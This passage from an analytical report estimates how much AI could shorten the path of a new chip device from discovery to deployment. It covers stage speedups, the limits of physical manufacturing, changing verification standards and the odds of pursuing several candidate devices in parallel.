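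If process integration took only one year for such a device, the path would take 12 years without AI and 6.5 in the middle case, a speedup of 1.85. The device would arrive much sooner, but AI's contribution would hardly change. But if AI had found this easy device in place of one that needed the full 15 years, the whole reduction from 15 years to 6.5 would be due to AI, a speedup of 2.3.

Skipping work early on can also postpone it. The ferroelectric transistors wore out too soon, so engineers had to go back and improve them.

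Allyn-Feuer and Sanders imagine a case in which discovery is no obstacle. A brilliant inventor solves the main problems of computing with DNA, buys a factory and unveils a chip in 2027. To get it into an iPhone, she still has to increase production, earn Apple's trust, and wait while programmers write compilers and libraries. Apple also settles its designs and contracts in advance, which would add at least a couple of years.

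A data-center chip for a few AI programs would face fewer of these obstacles, particularly if its developer were also its customer, as OpenAI is with Jalapeño. A company can shorten the later stages by choosing its market well, but it can't skip them.

### How much the old durations matter

In the example path, process integration takes 27 percent of the time and software adoption takes 7 percent. A real device could have a very different history, and past projects also include years when nobody needed the device. Both objections are correct, but they affect the speedup less than one might expect.

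| Change to the old path | Old total (years) | Middle case (years) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 8.2 | 1.82 |
| Discovery takes 10 years, not 3 | 22 | 11.1 | 1.98 |
| Process integration takes 8 years, not 4 | 19 | 10.5 | 1.80 |
| The ramp takes 4 years, not 2 | 17 | 9.8 | 1.74 |

The end-to-end speedup lies between the smallest and largest stage speedups, whatever the old durations were. In the middle case, those are about 1.3 for the ramp and 2.4 for discovery and circuit design, so even a path that was almost entirely discovery couldn't become five times faster.

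The date of deployment is much more sensitive to the length of the original path. IFP, an American think tank, says new materials take an average of 20 years to get from the laboratory to deployment. A 20-year path with the same proportions would also speed up by a factor of 1.82, but it would still take 11 years. Estimates of AI's speedup may therefore agree closely even when forecasts of the deployment date differ by several years.

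### Whether physical work could speed up more

Process integration, validation and the ramp take seven of the 15 years. If all three reached their high speedups, they would still take 3.5 years. The whole path would then be at most 4.3 times faster, even if AI did the other four stages instantly. A larger speedup would require much faster physical work.

Davidson and colleagues think the stages with the shortest delays could speed up first and help produce better AI, which could then find ways to shorten the longer delays. On the middle path, a device that entered discovery in late 2026 would reach process integration in spring 2029 and the ramp in early 2033, so engineers would have AI for the ramp that was more than six years newer than today's. This is a good reason not to treat the low case as the most likely one for the later stages.

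Davidson and his colleagues also point out that fruit flies, each with a brain, can double their numbers in days. Physical systems that compute can therefore multiply very quickly, although they acknowledge that this doesn't prove machines could make chips as fast. Even if machines could, a new device made with today's deposition and etching tools wouldn't benefit.

Removing waiting time is a more practical way to speed up physical work. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* describes Capable, a drug-discovery company that set out to accelerate its work with AI. To shorten its schedule, Capable built its own facility for animal tests, had test protocols approved in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. The Berkeley A-Lab now combines its robots with an AI agent that interprets results and proposes the next experiments, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps.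 Can the science keep up?* That could remove the wait between experiments.

A foundry could do something similar by giving a new device's test wafers priority. If each cycle took five weeks in the factory instead of ten, and AI achieved its high case of eight cycles with half a week of analysis each, process integration would take 44 weeks instead of 208. With the middle speedups for the other stages, the whole path would take 6.8 years, a speedup of 2.2. Only part of the gain would come from AI, because the foundry could give the wafers priority without it. But AI might make the expense easier to justify if it let engineers learn more from each batch.

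An engineer who develops AI for a Samsung chip factory in the United States is more pessimistic in *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, which considers what would happen if AI could do all digital office work at ten times human speed. The engineer guesses that manufacturing capacity for advanced chips would grow by 16.8 to 18.2 percent a year instead of 14 percent. It would then double in 4.1 to 4.5 years instead of 5.3, or 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. This speedup is for the whole industry, not the ramp of one device, but it falls within the range of 1.1 to 1.5 for the manufacturing ramp.

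The engineer explains that a change at step 50 of the process may cause a defect at step 350, and that some defects appear only when a factory runs 1,000 wafers a day. Sensors may also miss the information that AI would need to find the cause. Concrete often takes about a month to reach full strength, and new equipment has to run for weeks or months before some faults appear. The engineer thinks humanoid robots would add little because advanced factories already process wafers automatically and need people mainly for maintenance and repairs.

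The engineer would reconsider if AI could predict yield accurately without test wafers, or if ASML increased its output from about 65 EUV machines a year to more than 200 within two years. Under its most ambitious plans, ASML would reach about 110 in 2028. An accurate yield simulator would matter more for a new device, since it could eliminate learning cycles during process integration and also shorten the production ramp.

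Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, expects dramatic gains where intelligence is the limit, modest ones in mixed work, and hardly any where the limit is truly physical. Most of the stages classed as physical in this report are mixed. A wafer's time in a furnace is physical, but choosing the next recipe isn't, and the wait for the furnace depends partly on money. The estimates therefore allow a 2.5-fold speedup for process integration but none for the aging test.

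### Standards that change along the way

The estimates assume that a device must meet the same standard with AI as without it. An operator could instead accept less proof and look for faults after deployment. If the operator skipped both the aging test and the trials before moving production work, the middle path would shorten by less than four months and the speedup would rise from 1.82 to 1.89. That seems a small gain for the risk of a fault that affects every chip.

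Faster tools could also raise standards. Wang warns that engineers may produce more design variants, require stronger proof of correctness, and add physical checks. If the extra work of managing evidence and approvals in his central scenario rose from 3 to 20 percent of the old project time, the speedup would fall from 1.47 to 1.18. Customers might get a more reliable chip, but later than the speed of the tools suggests.

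AI may save some of this checking time too. Wang proposes recording which parts of a design each test depends on, so that engineers repeat only the tests that a change affects. In his invented example, checks take 70 percent of the original time, and the whole job goes only 1.235 times faster when AI writes the design 20 times faster. If engineers also had to repeat only a quarter of the checks, and keeping the records took 4 percent of the original time, the whole job would go about three times as fast as it did originally.

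That saving would disappear for a change that affected the whole chip, such as a revision to the basic transistor. In Wang's example, the speedup for such a change would be only 1.18, less than if nobody had kept the records. A new device is likely to cause many such changes while process engineers are adjusting its recipe.

### Several devices at once

The example path follows a single device that succeeds, but most candidates fail. If AI made it cheaper to develop candidates, companies could pursue several at the same time. Suppose each has a 10 percent chance of reaching deployment and the outcomes are independent. The chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

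1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65

Ten independent candidates, each with a 10 percent chance of success, have a 65 percent chance of producing at least one success, even if AI does nothing to improve any one device. Trying them in parallel can also save many years compared with trying them in turn. Suppose process integration takes four years and decides whether a candidate succeeds. A single pilot line could try two candidates in eight years, with a 19 percent chance of at least one success. If AI made the line twice as fast, it could try four in the same time, for a 34 percent chance. Ten lines working in parallel would have a 65 percent chance after four years, without any help from AI.

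The comparison leaves out the cost of ten pilot lines and the engineers to run them. AI can propose ten candidates far more easily than a company can build those lines, so the benefit will be largest for candidates that can share existing tools or that engineers can reject after a cheap test.

Candidates may also fail for the same reason. Several might depend on the same unfamiliar material, or lose their customers when silicon improves. Suppose there is an even chance that conditions turn out well, giving each candidate an 18 percent chance of success, or badly, giving each 2 percent. The average is still 10 percent, but the chance that at least one of the ten succeeds falls from 65 percent to 52 percent. If all ten depended on a single event with a 10 percent chance, ten candidates would be no more likely to produce a success than one.

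Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered whether they had neglected parallel paths. Their 20 percent chance of invention covers every kind of device, so it should not be applied separately to each of the nine families of candidates they list. Ten independent candidates with about a 2 percent chance each would together have the same 20 percent chance of at least one success. Someone who gives each of ten candidates a 10 percent chance is therefore much more optimistic about each device, not just about the benefit of trying several.

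Pursuing more candidate devices mainly raises the chance that at least one will reach a data center. It shortens the path only if several succeed and the companies can deploy the one that is ready first. If ten independent candidates each have a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that two or more succeed is only 26 percent.
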